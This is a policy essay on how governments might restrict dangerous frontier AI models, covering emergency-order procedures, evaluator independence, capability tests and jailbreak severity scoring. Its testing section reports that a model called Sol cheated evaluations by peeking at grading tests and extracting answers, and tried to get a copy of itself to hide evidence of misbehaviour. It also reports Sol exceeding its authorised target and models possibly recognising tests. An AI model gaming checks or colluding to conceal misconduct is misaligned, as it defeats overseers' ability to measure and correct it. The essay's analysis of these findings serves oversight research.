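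The signatories also wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, which fits with leaving general rules until later. Because the steps are not yet law, the government's only quick way to deal with a signatory that neglects its controls is to use some other power against that company, as it did in June.

### Following a standard nobody can read

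The main difficulty with this view is that developers can't comply with a standard they can't read. A company with forty employees might train a model that is good at finding software flaws. If it wasn't invited to the August briefing, it wouldn't know what score would make its model a covered one, how the government would protect the weights, or whether a bad result would delay its launch. Semafor reported industry concerns that such companies might not volunteer for review. The difficulty is smaller for the companies that officials briefed, but Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that few open-source developers were among them.

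The best reply is that EO 14409 lets developers ask whether a model still under development is covered, so they could find out well before launch. American tax officials do something similar when they tell a taxpayer in advance how they will treat a planned transaction. An answer about a company's own model may be more useful than a published rule, because the company doesn't have to guess how officials will interpret the rule. Officials could also show the framework to any serious developer under a confidentiality agreement. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* points out that confidentiality helps developers too, since they want to stop their models from spreading.

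But the company has to be able to rely on the answer. A taxpayer who described the transaction accurately can usually rely on the answer they were given. Section 5(c) of EO 14409, however, says the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so officials could tell a company in May that its model isn't covered and change their minds in June. The Commerce Department could also restrict a model that the NSA had finished testing. Anthropic reportedly notified officials before it released Fable 5, but that did not prevent the June order. The framework did not exist then and may protect companies better, but most of them can't check whether it does.

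An answer about one model also doesn't tell a company whether officials treat its rivals the same way. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models have crossed it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. The centres have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, while the agencies would still make the final decision about each model. The proposal's author expects the extra time and money to be manageable because the centres already work for the Defense Department.

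## The case for a fixed public process first

Many critics of the June order think the government should be able to block a dangerous model, but they object to officials improvising the procedure. Under a fixed public process, the government would publish its criteria for restricting a model, an independent body would make the technical finding, the company would receive reasons, and someone outside the department would review the decision. A law establishing this process could still let officials act within hours.

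### The proposals

On 10 June, two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed regulation modelled on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Anthropic had until then mostly supported laws that require disclosure, but Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure is no longer enough. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model if the tests showed it to be unacceptably dangerous, subject to protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

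Anthropic (2026) published a longer framework with several options for limiting this power. In the strictest version, the agency could not act on its own view of the risk. It would need one of four grounds:

- the developer had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations;
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- an assessment found that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards running.

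The agency would then have to ask a court for a remedy, such as a fine, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. If a catastrophe was imminent, the restriction could take effect before the court ruled, but it would end after a set period unless the court upheld it.

Anthropic had a direct interest in this argument. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios expected critics to accuse the company of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The framework partly addresses that criticism by exempting developers that earn no more than $500 million a year from AI and spend no more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. From 12 June, Anthropic was also the target of an order issued without the fair process it was asking for. Amodei's essay had taken this position before the order, but the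 Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk when he wrote it, so he had good reason to worry about favouritism.

The strict version would have helped Anthropic in June. It requires evaluators to have no financial interest in the developer, and Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's finding would not have counted as an independent evaluation, and the agency would have had to wait for someone else to confirm it. This is a weakness in the proposal, because the person who discovers a new jailbreak may well be a customer, an investor or a rival.

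People with less at stake want something similar. Rozenshtein finds the legal authority for the order plausible, but still calls the order a "standardless export letter". He argues that Congress has to set meaningful standards and a defined process if the federal government intends to switch frontier models on and off.

The four members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June asked about each part of such a process. In the letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, they asked whether the department had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem, who could restore access, and how long the decision would take. They also asked whether Commerce would use public rulemaking if it meant to extend the control to other developers. At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that officials increasingly make major policy through private letters to individual companies,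 S&P Global reported.

SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led the group of security professionals who published the open letter on Sunday 14 June. The signatories wrote that models like Mythos are "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Their argument implies that the general test for acting should be whether a model gives attackers something they can't already get.

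Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, compares two approaches. The incremental-risk approach restricts a model only if it has a sensitive ability that other models lack. The alternative restricts any model with a sensitive ability, however many others share it. He takes the alternative seriously because waiting for proof that an ability is new may mean acting too late, but it could cover nearly every frontier model. In his view, the government can already test models but lacks a published standard for which findings lead to which restrictions. To write one, officials would have to choose between the two approaches.

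Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) focuses more on the effects abroad. In early June, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it days later. The think tank argues that such reversals are bad for investors, and that shutting out allied governments and their AI safety institutes weakens the cooperation a shared crisis would require. With a published process, foreigners would at least know what could end their access, though they wouldn't be guaranteed it.

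### Emergency powers in other fields

In American aviation, officials can act first and face a review within days. If FAA inspectors conclude that an airline has been faking its maintenance records, and the agency's head thinks there is an emergency, the statute (published on GovInfo) lets him issue an order immediately, with or without notice. The order must include the findings of fact behind it, and the airline stops flying that day.

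The airline then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to decide whether the emergency is real. Under the U.S. Code (2020), the Board must decide within five days and suspends the order if it finds no emergency. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 49, §44709*, the Board must finish the full appeal within 60 days, after which the losing side can go to court.

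Congress added the five-day review in 2000, decades after the FAA began its work. AVweb's *The "Hoover Dam"* reports that pilots' unions and airline associations supported it as "due process to certificate holders where now none exists", though the article questions how meaningful the review is. Emergency powers over AI could easily exist long before a review of them is added.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can also make an order effective immediately, for example to ban someone from nuclear work. Under federal regulations published in the eCFR, the recipient can ask a presiding officer to set aside the immediate effect on the ground that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The NRC's staff must then show adequate evidence. The NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) clarified who bears the burden of proof and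 confirmed that the presiding officer can order live testimony.

The staff have failed to meet even this low standard. On 22 September 2020 Joseph Shea challenged an order banning him from work licensed by the NRC. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2020) granted his motion on 3 November. *Nuclear Employer Alert*, a law firm's account, explains that the staff needed adequate evidence that Shea had knowingly engaged in deliberate misconduct, and had not presented it. The board belongs to the NRC, so an agency's own judges can overrule its staff. But the decision took six weeks, which is a long time to be out of work and would be a very long time for an AI model to be off the market.

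For medicines, Congress gave the power to a more senior official. Under section 505(e) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the health secretary can immediately suspend a drug's approval after finding an imminent hazard to public health. The secretary can't delegate this decision, and must promptly notify the company and offer it an expedited hearing.

| Field | Who can act at once | Required finding | Review | If the finding fails |
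|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | The head of the FAA | A safety emergency that needs immediate action | A separate agency decides within five days of a request | The Board suspends the order while the appeal continues |
| Nuclear power | The NRC | Adequate evidence for the order and for its immediate effect | The NRC's own judges; six weeks in Shea's case | The judges lift the immediate effect |
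| Medicines | The health secretary in person | An imminent hazard to public health | An expedited hearing, with no fixed number of days | The company keeps its approval |

In all three fields, somebody can stop the dangerous activity before any hearing. Most of these orders also concern people or companies that already hold a licence or approval under published standards, so the reviewer can compare the facts with those standards. AI developers don't need a licence to release a model, so if a law copied only the five-day review, the reviewer would be left to ask whether officials were sincerely worried, and they nearly always would be. The law would also need a published list of the hazards that justify an order.

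### A five-step emergency order

The following procedure is an illustration rather than anyone's proposal. Its review deadlines come from aviation and its standard of evidence comes from nuclear regulation.

1. The commerce secretary may restrict a model at once, given adequate evidence that it helps users with a hazard on a published list and that they couldn't get the same help from models already available.
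2. The company receives the evidence and the conditions for lifting the order along with the order itself. If some of the evidence is classified, only staff or lawyers with security clearance see that part.
3. Within three days, technical assessors from outside the Commerce Department repeat the test and try it on rival models.
4. The company has 48 hours to request a review. A judge decides within five days of the request whether there is an emergency, and suspends the order if there isn't.
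5. The order expires after 14 days unless a court extends it. The government publishes a summary of its reasons either way.

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Under step 1, officials could have shown that somebody had bypassed a safeguard, but they would have had more trouble showing that the bypass gave attackers anything new. The order might have failed at this step unless the government had better evidence than it has published.

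Step 2 would have made the most difference that weekend if it had passed. Anthropic says it had only a vague letter and verbal evidence. With the evidence in hand, the company would have known on Friday night whether officials were worried about Amazon's technique, foreign access to the model, or both, and could have started on the right remedy.

The assessors would have reported by Monday evening. Three days is probably enough to repeat a known technique on a few programs and compare the results with those of GPT-5.5 and other models. It isn't enough to measure everything Fable 5 can do, so the published hazard would have to be narrow.

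Anthropic would have had until Sunday evening to request a review, and a judge would have ruled by Friday 19 June. If the assessors had confirmed that weaker models gave the same help, the judge would probably have suspended the order that day, 11 days before Lutnick withdrew it. If they had found that Fable 5 gave much more help, the order would have stayed in force, and Anthropic would have known what it had to fix. Without an extension, the order would have expired on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly cleared Mythos 5.

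The outcome depends heavily on the criterion in step 1. If Congress had chosen Hoefer's second approach, comparing its model with weaker ones wouldn't have helped Anthropic, because the ability would have counted as dangerous in any model. But officials would then have had to explain why they left those other models alone.

The judge could also make a mistake. An airline that wrongly gets its planes back may have a fatal crash, and Congress accepted that risk when it let the Board suspend FAA orders. The risk may be harder to accept for a model that can help design a pathogen. For the worst hazards, a legislature could keep the order in force until the assessors had finished, but the model would then stay suspended longer if officials turned out to be wrong.

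### Who makes the technical finding

CAISI is the obvious body to do the testing, but it is part of the Commerce Department, so in June its staff worked under the secretary who signed the order.

The U.S. center is also small. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), published on 8 November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. At the time, it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Some of the testing is unusually hard. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents behave, even when they book a flight. An agent can book the right flight but make a serious mistake in the process, so testers have to examine every step.

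A small budget could influence which models the government restricts. Hoefer points out that deciding whether a model adds anything new requires deep, current knowledge of what models around the world can do. Checking whether it has a sensitive ability is much easier. An underfunded centre may therefore come to rely on the second, broader test, whether or not it is the better one.

Capacity matters just as much when testing is compulsory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would require a CAISI evaluation before release but let developers release anyway if the centre missed its deadline. The institute concludes that this requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

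Changes of leadership have made the centre look less independent. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Collin Burns as director in the spring after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The White House could reasonably have kept him as director and excluded him from cases involving Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would also serve as acting head of the centre.

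Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the president's June executive order. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote a letter that month supporting more research by the centre, which he argued helps American developers compete (Budd, 2026). By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

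More recently, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that the connection could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point. Senior officials made the June decision within about a day of Amazon's warning, and a technical adviser already in those conversations could have asked how Fable 5 compared with other models.

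Being close to the president helps an organisation give advice before an order, but makes it harder for the same organisation to check the order afterwards. One solution is for CAISSI to help officials decide whether to act under step 1, and for another organisation, such as one of the federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists recommends, to repeat the tests under step 3.

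Anthropic would begin with private evaluators. Its framework suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random, so that developers can't choose the most lenient. A government agency might eventually take over the work. The Associated Press notes that developers can currently limit outside evaluators' access or choose not to use them. Assessors who had three days to report on an emergency order would need a legal right to test the model.

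### Delay and secrecy

At the July hearing, a Republican member asked Kessler whether Congress should examine his agency's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Officials who want discretion can object more specifically that a public process is slow and may reveal details that help an attacker.

A review that comes after the order doesn't delay it. Passing the law is a bigger source of delay. Amodei himself complains that Congress can take several years to act, while AI changes enormously. The view is hard to defend if it requires a government to leave every model alone until a law passes, because a dangerous one could remain available for a long time. Until Congress acts, the Commerce Department could publish its own criteria and deadlines for letters like the one it sent to Anthropic.

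Secrecy is a fair concern when the evidence includes a working jailbreak or an intercepted message. The four members of Congress offered to hear the department's answers in a classified meeting. Anthropic's framework lets developers remove sensitive passages from public reports as long as they say what kind of information is missing, and the government could do the same with its reasons. A company would still be at a disadvantage, because its engineers may be the only people who can spot a mistake in the evidence, and they may not have clearance to read it. But the government could already publish the deadlines, the list of hazards and the name of the official who decides, since these would be of little use to an attacker.

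## Whether dangerous capability can be measured well enough

Capability thresholds and emergency orders both depend on a test whose result can be defended if challenged. Suppose the company that trained Heron, the invented model that took over six of ten practice hospital networks, disputes the result in court. It might show that another laboratory ran the same test and got four, that six was a lucky score, or that nobody has linked the practice networks to attacks on real hospitals. The regulator might reply that the company trained Heron to do badly on the test and that the true figure is higher. A legal threshold therefore needs a test that other people can repeat, that developers and models can't easily manipulate, that has a known margin of error, and that is related to real harm.

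The regulator can use statistics to calculate part of the margin of error. If Heron has a 60 per cent chance of taking over any one network, it will still take over fewer than five out of ten on about one test in six. A weaker model with a 40 per cent chance will take over at least five on more than one test in three. If the regulator builds 100 equally hard networks and sets the threshold at 50, Heron will score below it on only about one test in 60. These figures assume that everyone agrees on how to run the test and what counts as a success, and in 2026 those choices sometimes affected the results more than chance did.

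### How testers' choices change a score

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of a skilled person's work, that it completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark it. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

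| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

A law that required stronger safeguards at 50 hours would exempt Sol under METR's usual method but cover it under either alternative. METR does not consider any of the figures robust. Part of the problem is that METR has few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in its collection are meant to take 16 hours or more.

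METR's usual method makes sense for measuring how much honest work a model can do. A regulator worried about hacking might count the same attempts differently, because a model that breaks into the marking system has shown some of the ability the regulator is looking for.

METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. This expert judgment is probably sound, but a company or rival that wanted to challenge it would have little to re-run. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's report before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

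A model's score can depend as much on the software around it as on how its answers are marked. Testers use a program called a harness to pass each problem to the model and carry out its replies. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores on a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with a standard harness, in which it kept only the notes it chose to write. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's features for preserving its reasoning and condensing long conversations, and that run cost about $7,000 less. With OpenAI's features and its reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7 per cent.

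In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect on Sol. People nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made the same comparison.

A hacking test, like a puzzle-game test, can use either a standard harness or the strongest one available. A standard harness treats companies equally, but the strongest gives a better idea of the danger because a serious attacker would use it. A law could require both tests and base the safeguards on the higher score. It would also need to limit how long testers can spend looking for a better harness, because otherwise no result would be final.

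### Deciding that Astra was Critical

OpenAI defines Critical, its highest level for hacking ability, by what a model can do rather than by a single score. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

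On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra's early test results were strong enough that it could not rule out this level. On 18 August its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence". On 1 September, after more evaluations, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that OpenAI believed Astra met the threshold.

Outsiders could not have reached this conclusion from the published scores. The programmer Simon Willison lists results from two tests, ExploitBench, on which Astra scored 100 per cent and Sol 78.5 per cent, and ExploitGym, on which Astra scored 42.4 per cent and Sol 30.3 per cent. OpenAI had rated Sol one level lower, at High, but neither test has a score that separates High from Critical. Somebody has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well protected they must be. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced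 Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that setting and evaluating such thresholds can be difficult, although every member company has identified advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

The 25 days between the two announcements suggest a useful rule for doubtful cases. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already slowing the release when it could not yet rule out the Critical level. A law could likewise require precautions until the developer has evidence that its model is below a threshold. The public would then bear less of the risk when tests are inconclusive. But developers may never be able to rule out some abilities, in which case the rule would cover every new frontier model.

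### Tests that resemble real harm

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models on practice networks called cyber ranges. These are closer to a real attack than separate puzzles are, because a model has to chain many steps together. If a model completes a range, a regulator has good evidence that it can attack similar networks. The result is weaker evidence that it can attack a hospital whose staff might notice the intruder and cut off access, unless the testers include defenders. After Mythos completed both of the institute's ranges, they could no longer show how much better the next model was.

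Testers can't safely measure a model's ability to help make chemical weapons by letting it help someone make one. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes an alternative called DualChem, which the testing company Scale AI developed with the US government's centre. Its 600 questions cover realistic work that could have a good or a bad purpose, such as synthesising a protein. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

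Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model answered roughly 67 per cent correctly. With 600 questions, the margin of error due to chance is about four percentage points either way, so DualChem can distinguish a strong model from an average one fairly reliably. Scale also does not circulate the questions, because models tend to learn widely distributed tests.

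It is much harder to connect 67 per cent with a danger to the public. Scale is concerned with how much a model helps a novice, but that depends on what the novice could do without it and on how much of the work happens at a laboratory bench. A legislature could set a threshold at 70 per cent and have a repeatable test, but it would have very little reason for choosing that number.

Scale also found that models usually answered questions even when they identified a possible harmful use. It had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

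### Models that recognise a test

A model can realise that it is being tested even if the questions are secret. METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation and its surroundings. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki expects such awareness to increase in more capable models.

A model that recognises a test could hide an ability or behave unusually well. This concern is reasonable because the incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by Sol to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. However, METR did not report that Sol did badly on purpose, and it gave no figure for how much awareness of being tested changed Sol's scores.

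METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved. It could read Sol's reasoning directly, and OpenAI avoids training its models on their written reasoning, which makes them less likely to learn to disguise it. METR would worry more about a future model that showed far fewer bad tendencies, because training might have taught that model to avoid detection.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards used in the public product, and OpenAI's announcement of Astra reported 0 per cent for Astra. This result is hard to interpret because OpenAI may have made Astra much better behaved, or Astra may have recognised a situation that resembled a famous incident. A regulator could try to distinguish between these explanations by testing Astra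 in scenarios that OpenAI had never seen and by monitoring it during ordinary work.

### Raw capability and residual risk

Testing a model without its safeguards measures its raw capability. Residual risk is the chance of harm that remains once the safeguards are working. OpenAI assesses the two separately under its *Preparedness Framework*. It won't release a model with High capability until safeguards have reduced the risk enough, and for Critical capability it also requires safeguards during development.

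OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) applied this distinction to Astra on 3 September, when the company released the model despite its Critical rating, citing stronger protections. OpenAI warned that these protections might misclassify legitimate work as misuse, and that software connected directly to Astra would then stop its task.

Rules on public release should be based on residual risk, because a ban on every model with high raw capability would have kept Astra from hospitals and banks that wanted to repair their own systems. Residual risk does not account for theft, however, since a stolen copy runs without the filters, so rules on theft should be based on raw capability.

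Testers can compare safeguards fairly well by attacking several models in the same way. The research organisation FAR.AI did this with four frontier models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. It found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest, covering weapons and cyber threats, and none in the two strongest. This is good evidence that some safeguards are much better than others, but even the strongest may be breakable, since another team might know an attack that FAR.AI did not try.

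### Scoring a jailbreak

When someone finds a jailbreak, a regulator needs to know how serious it is. Anthropic proposes five grades, from informational to critical, each several times more serious than the one below. Testers would add up points on four criteria: capability gain over existing tools, breadth, ease of weaponisation (how little work it takes to mount an attack) and discoverability (how easily an attacker could obtain the technique). Anthropic still described this version as an early draft in late November, alongside the Frontier Model Forum's similar scale.

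Security teams already use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to score software flaws from 0 to 10, and Anthropic cites it as an example of the kind of agreed standard that jailbreaks lack. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the new scale for jailbreaks as explicitly modelled on CVSS.

Jailbreaks are harder to score than software flaws. A given version of a program either contains a flaw or doesn't, whereas a jailbreak may work once in twenty attempts and stop working when the developer adjusts a filter. The CVSS base score describes the flaw itself, but a jailbreak's score depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could have been severe. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same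 answer would gain an attacker nothing.

Anthropic stops scoring a jailbreak if the capability gain is zero. Anthropic says weaker models could produce what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5, so the jailbreak behind the June order would probably get the lowest grade on its scale. The criterion may still be sound, but a government should choose the tools for comparison itself.

The choice of weights can also decide a case. Suppose a researcher spends several days disguising a request as a repair job, and Heron finally writes an attack on one brand of hospital software that even experts could not have written with existing tools. She tells only the company. Here is how her jailbreak scores on an invented version of the scale, with 0 to 3 points for each criterion.

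| Criterion | Finding | Equal weights | Capability gain counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Beyond what experts could do | 3 | 9 |
| Breadth | One brand of software | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of weaponisation | Several days of skilled prompting | 1 | 1 |
| Discoverability | Known only to her and the company | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 5 of 12 (42%) | 11 of 18 (61%) |

If the law requires a company to withdraw its model at 50 per cent, Heron can stay on the market when the weights are equal but must be withdrawn when capability gain counts three times as much. More testing can't settle which weights are right, because the choice depends on whether a legislature is more worried about one devastating attack or thousands of small ones.

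Another existing scale, 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, supports a programme that pays people for finding jailbreaks and uses different criteria. It bases 40 per cent of the score on how many companies and models a technique affects. The rest is split equally between how well the technique works across subjects and how dangerous its output is. The researcher's technique would score lower because it works only on Heron, although that would not make it less dangerous to the hospitals.

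If somebody then posts her technique online, discoverability rises from 0 to 3 and the total under equal weights becomes 8 of 12. The company then has to withdraw Heron, although the model has not changed. That is reasonable, because many more people can now use the attack, but it means a score can go out of date in a day.

Anthropic would let testers raise the final grade above the calculated one, but never lower it. They might do this if a narrow jailbreak had revealed a critical flaw in very common software. This works well for a company deciding how quickly to respond. In a law, it would restore some of the discretion that a published scale should limit, so someone independent would have to review any decision to raise a grade.

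### The perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed a measure based on perplexity, which can be calculated without testing a model on any dangerous task. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a piece of text. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is usually a word or part of one. The higher the probabilities it gives to the tokens that actually come next, the lower its perplexity.

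OpenAI reports the logarithm of this figure. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is below 0.8 for recent models. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37 per cent. A model at 0.76, the level at which OpenAI began to see groundbreaking mathematics, gives it a probability of about 47 per cent.

Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they could monitor their models better. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit or date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that the proposal doesn't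 specify who would verify that a developer had made enough progress on monitoring.

Perplexity thresholds have advantages over compute thresholds. Perplexity falls when a developer finds a more efficient way to train a model, even if the amount of compute stays the same. Developers can also measure perplexity early, before they teach the model to use tools or follow instructions.

But perplexity doesn't reflect much of what developers do next. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 might have allowed most of the progress between the two models. A developer near the limit could also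 improve its model by putting more effort into reasoning.

Companies' figures are hard to compare because companies divide text into tokens differently and use different test material. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code. Microsoft could report a comparable figure, 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, only because OpenAI shared the test and both companies divide text the same way. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring prediction per byte of text rather than per token. That would remove the problem of differing tokens, but an independent body would still have to choose the text and keep it secret.

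An average can also conceal important mistakes. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) studies models that copy long strings of zeros and ones. It proves that, for a common type of model, if the model copies one long string correctly and with great confidence, there is another that it gets wrong with almost no effect on perplexity. For example, a model may copy a long row of zeros perfectly but miss a single 1 at the end, and that mistake barely changes the average because the model copies so many zeros correctly.

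They also showed that a more accurate model can have worse perplexity if it is too confident. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. One is right 80 per cent of the time and always 80 per cent confident, which gives a log-perplexity of about 0.50. The other is right 85 per cent of the time but always 99 per cent confident, which gives about 0.70. The second model scores worse because perplexity heavily penalises confident mistakes.

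These results come from simple tasks and do not show that perplexity ranks frontier models badly. A bigger problem for a law is that perplexity has not been linked to harm. Pachocki himself says it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, and he doesn't know the lowest possible score. Near that minimum, a small improvement could bring a large increase in ability, so a limit that looked cautious might apply too late.

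### Rules that present tests can support

Perplexity and short hacking tests, like compute thresholds, are good enough for deciding which models to examine more closely, since a false alarm leads only to extra testing. OpenAI recommends using perplexity alongside other evaluations. A law could let any of several measures trigger the closer examination, so that a developer could not avoid it with a favorable result on just one.

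Assessors can also use tests to compare models under fixed conditions. In the emergency procedure outlined earlier, they had three days to try one jailbreak on Fable 5 and on its rivals. They could compare the results without knowing everything any model could do, as long as they used the same harness and number of attempts for each.

A test that clearly finds a dangerous capability can justify compulsory safeguards. If a model repeatedly takes over realistic networks without cheating, it has that ability, and better testing tools would only strengthen the finding. A test that finds no dangerous capability is much weaker evidence, because the testers may have used poor tools or the model may have held back. A law should therefore not treat a pass as proof of safety. It should let a developer whose model passes go ahead for a limited period, and require new tests whenever the developer adds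 tools or retrains the model.

Nobody can yet justify an automatic ban at one exact score. For Heron, a regulator could require safeguards at eight or more networks out of ten, require nothing extra below three, and order a larger test with expert review for results in between. The developer would take precautions until that review was finished. Two models scoring 49 and 51 per cent would then get the same scrutiny, rather than one being banned and the other allowed.

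Current tests cannot justify certifying that safeguards are unbreakable, or provide a precise estimate of how many deaths a model might cause. For engineered diseases, nobody can ethically run the experiment that would connect a test score to an outbreak. A legislature that sets a threshold for such diseases is judging how much risk is acceptable, and should explain that judgment in the law instead of presenting the number as a scientific finding.

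## Whether a single incident teaches the right lesson

Investigators can often establish how an accident happened. A legislature also needs to know how likely it was, whether the people involved behaved unreasonably, and whether the next accident will resemble it. Experiments suggest that people judge both the likelihood of an accident and the conduct of those involved differently once they know the outcome.

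### Judgement after the event

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested for it in a 1975 paper, later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Four other groups did the same after reading an extra sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the true one, and this sentence was false for three of those groups.

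Students who had read nothing about the result gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57 per cent. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with 80 to 100 students in each, which allowed 24 such comparisons. Students who were told an outcome rated it more likely in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who believed the British had won rated this the most relevant fact, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it much lower. Knowing the outcome could easily affect people who investigate an AI incident in the same way. The server failure at OpenAI on 4 July now looks like an obvious sign that agents were communicating, but the staff who repaired it did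 not know what would follow.

Later researchers have mostly found a smaller effect. They often measure it as d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average d of 0.39. At that size, a randomly chosen person who knows the result will give a higher estimate than a randomly chosen person who doesn't about 61 per cent of the time. An earlier review of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), found a correlation of 0.17, roughly equivalent to a d of 0.35.

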